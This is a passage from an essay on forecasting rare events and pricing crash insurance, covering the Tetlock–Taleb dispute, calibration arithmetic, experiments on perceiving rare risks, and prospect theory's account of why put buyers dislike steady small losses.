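Larger studies have since supported the complaint about accuracy. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models that the American public health agency listed did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. Giving a range did not solve the problem. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts were worst while cases were rising, when people needed them most. During the growth of three of the big waves, the ranges that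 should have contained 95 per cent of outcomes contained fewer than half.

### Tetlock's reply

In their COVID-19 paper, Taleb and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" because it used sports-like contests to study extremes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered that it was meant to help intelligence analysts, and had never been meant for extremes. Its average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower (more accurate) than those of the official control group, rival teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to secret information. They compared Taleb's dismissal to rejecting a 30 per cent improvement in eyesight because people still could not see predators miles away.

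They also argued that the two programmes complement each other. Forecasters try to separate real warnings from false ones, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In their illustrative figures, a superforecaster who catches half of all real events raises a false alarm in 16 per cent of cases where no event occurs, compared with 31 per cent for an ordinary forecaster.

As with the crisis signals described earlier, most warnings of a rare event are false. If a crash comes in 2 per cent of years, the superforecaster's warnings are right 6 per cent of the time and the ordinary forecaster's 3 per cent. This calculation also relies on skill at ordinary questions carrying over to rare ones, and Tetlock and colleagues expect the power of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody has tested how rare events must be before the gains disappear.

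Their strongest point is that caution needs probabilities too. Without some way of dismissing far-fetched dangers, anybody with a frightening story could veto a new technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. A put buyer also needs probabilities. If a put costs 1 per cent of its payout in a crash, anyone who buys it to profit from the put itself is implicitly assuming that the chance of a crash is above 1 per cent, even if they never state a number.

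In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the proposed reconciliation. Taleb denied that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary, and said it meant the opposite. The 2013 abstract does contain a warning that hedging vanilla exposures with binary bets can be disastrous, which supports him on hedging. The new paper also showed how a small error in a probability can become a huge error in the size of the event. Under a power law, halving the probability raises the corresponding threshold by a factor of 2^(1/α), which increases it by 26 per cent at α = 3 and quadruples it at α = 0.5.

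The paper asked whether anybody would act differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15 to 17 per cent. Probably few would. But a rise from 1 to 2 per cent in the chance of a crash, a smaller change in percentage points, doubles the value of a put, so small differences in probability matter a great deal to Taleb's own trade.

Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to be as open about his hedging returns as they had been about their forecasts. Taleb replied that qualified investors could see Universa's audited record, and that a single record proves nothing anyway. He then asked why the superforecasters weren't rich, which was a request for the same kind of evidence. Their wealth is also a weak test of their skill, because the contests left out the market questions that would have made them rich. Relations between Tetlock and Taleb had soured long before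 this exchange. During the 2020 quarrel between Universa and AQR, Tetlock wrote on Twitter that he found Asness more convincing than Taleb, and called this one factor in the collapse of his collaboration with Taleb.

### One per cent or two

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a crash at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 2 per cent. A put that returns 67 times its yearly cost in a crash would lose a third of the buyer's money on average if the first forecaster is right, and gain a third if the second is.

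Each year without a crash is slightly better news for the first forecaster, who gave it a 99 per cent chance instead of 98. It multiplies the odds in her favour by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. A crash halves them, which cancels about 68 quiet years. If p is the true yearly chance and q is the other forecaster's figure, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the one who is right grows each year by an average of

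p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This comes to 0.0031 if the truth is 1 per cent and 0.0039 if it is 2. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so reaching odds of ten to one takes about 740 years on average in the first case and 590 in the second. Even after 740 years, the wrong forecaster has about one chance in eight of having the better record. Tetlock and colleagues accept that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such questions.

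The Brier score, on which lower is better, barely separates good forecasts of rare events from bad ones. If the true chance of a crash is 1 per cent, a forecaster who says 1 per cent will average 0.0198, while one who says 2 per cent and one who says a crash is impossible will both average 0.0200. A logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues suggest for remote events, at least gives an infinite penalty to the forecaster who called a crash impossible if one happens.

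Following many countries shortens the wait less than it would if their crashes were independent, because the worst crashes, such as those of 1929 and 2008, spread across much of the world. The table shows roughly how long it takes to reach ten to one when the true chance is 1 per cent. The last column assumes that when one market crashes, each of the others has about a 31 per cent chance of crashing in the same year.

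| Markets followed | Independent crashes | Partly shared crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 years | 740 years |
| 5 | 150 years | 330 years |
| 20 | 37 years | 250 years |
| 100 | 7 years | 230 years |

Because markets tend to crash together, 20 of them provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and adding 80 more provides little extra. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the chance of a crash is the same in every market and never changes. An analyst could test forecasters on smaller falls, which happen more often, but extrapolating from those to a crash depends on α, which Taleb's method estimates and a contest does not.

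### Asking people for very small probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has tried to study remote risks without waiting for them to happen. In a tournament on threats to human survival, superforecasters and subject experts gave their estimates and then spent months trying to persuade one another, which did little to close the gap between the two groups. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues reported in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025 that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and the median expert at 6 per cent.

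The institute's researchers also found that how a question is asked can matter more than who answers it. Members of the public who answered in percentages gave extinction a chance of a few per cent. Others, who first saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in the form "one in so many", typically gave answers thousands of times lower. Many people probably use "1 per cent" to mean "very unlikely", so when investors in a survey report a 1 per cent chance of a crash, it may be hard to tell whether they mean one in 100 or one in 10,000. Option prices have the advantage that somebody has to pay them, though they also include whatever the seller charges for bearing the risk.

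### Risks that people read about and risks that they live through

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared two ways of learning about a risk in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One group of students read the odds of two gambles and picked one. The other group was not told the odds, but could click two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice that counted.

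| Choice | Read the odds | Sampled the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A sure loss of 3 instead of a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| A 10% chance of winning 32 instead of a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| An 80% chance of winning 4 instead of a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |

The first row shows an insurance decision. Most people who read the odds chose to pay to avoid the rare loss, while most people who sampled accepted the risk. In the third row the rare event is winning nothing, and the students who sampled mostly ignored it too.

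Much of the difference comes from small samples. The typical student clicked about 15 times, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who samples an option with a 10 per cent chance of a loss seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. Only about 25 people in each group answered each question, but later research supports the main finding. In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined studies with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The gap held up, and small samples were its largest cause. It shrank but did not disappear when people had seen the rare event about as often as its true probability implied.

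The two results have opposite implications for option prices. People who read about a small risk give it too much weight. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory is the standard account of such choices. Under their 1992 estimates, people treat a 2 per cent chance of a loss as if it were about 6 per cent, and would pay roughly twice the fair price to insure against it. If investors think about crashes this way, puts will be too expensive, as Ilmanen argues.

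People who learn from experience should make the opposite mistake. If a crash has a 2 per cent chance each year, about two-thirds of traders with 20-year careers will never have seen one. Puts would then be too cheap after a long calm and too expensive after a crash.

Option prices have fit each of these biases at different times. Before October 1987, traders priced puts as though large crashes almost never happened, which is consistent with learning from recent experience. Afterwards, buyers overpaid for puts for more than 20 years, which is consistent with people remembering a vivid story about a crash. Neither bias explains why the overpricing later shrank. Students choosing between small sums also have little in common with a dealer who has a pricing model and limited capital.

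Taleb accepts that people overestimate small probabilities when an experimenter states the odds and fixes the prize, but he does not accept that this shows they overestimate real risks, whose size is open-ended. People who seem to exaggerate deaths from floods or tornadoes may be allowing for how bad such disasters can be. This criticism is fair for disasters with very fat tails. For share indices, the correction for size is about 1.5, which would justify only part of the excess in a price that is twice the fair one.

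There is also evidence of exaggeration outside the laboratory, among people paid to judge risk. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were heavily overconfident and especially prone to false positives, assigning too much probability to statements that turned out to be false.

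### Why steady small losses are hard to bear

A put buyer also has to live with the losses while waiting. In "Bleed or Blowup?" (2004), Taleb asked why so many investors prefer steady small gains with a rare ruinous loss to steady small losses with a rare large gain, and found part of the answer in prospect theory. Losing $200 at once hurts people less than losing $100 twice, and gaining $200 at once pleases them less than gaining $100 twice, so they would rather take their losses all together and their gains a little at a time.

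Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 figures show how strong the effect could be. In their formula, a gain of x feels like x^0.88, and a loss of the same size hurts 2.25 times as much as the gain pleases. Suppose a put buyer loses $1 on each of 99 days and gains $99 on the hundredth, so that she and the seller both break even. If each of them feels every day's result separately, the formula gives a total of −166 for the buyer and −29 for the seller, so the experience is bad for both but more than five times worse for the buyer.

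The sums depend on how often the buyer checks her account. If she checks only at the end of the hundred days, she sees a result of zero and feels neither a gain nor a loss. A pension fund would find its hedge easier to keep if it reported only the combined return on shares and puts.

Fund managers have another reason to prefer selling options, since they keep their past yearly bonuses even after a disaster. If these preferences governed the market, more investors would sell puts and puts would be cheap. Puts were instead expensive for the first two decades after 1987, so buyers' fear of a crash, or dealers' reluctance to bear the losses from one, must have outweighed these preferences. The preference for selling is easier to see in the recent popularity of funds that sell options and pay out the premiums as regular income.
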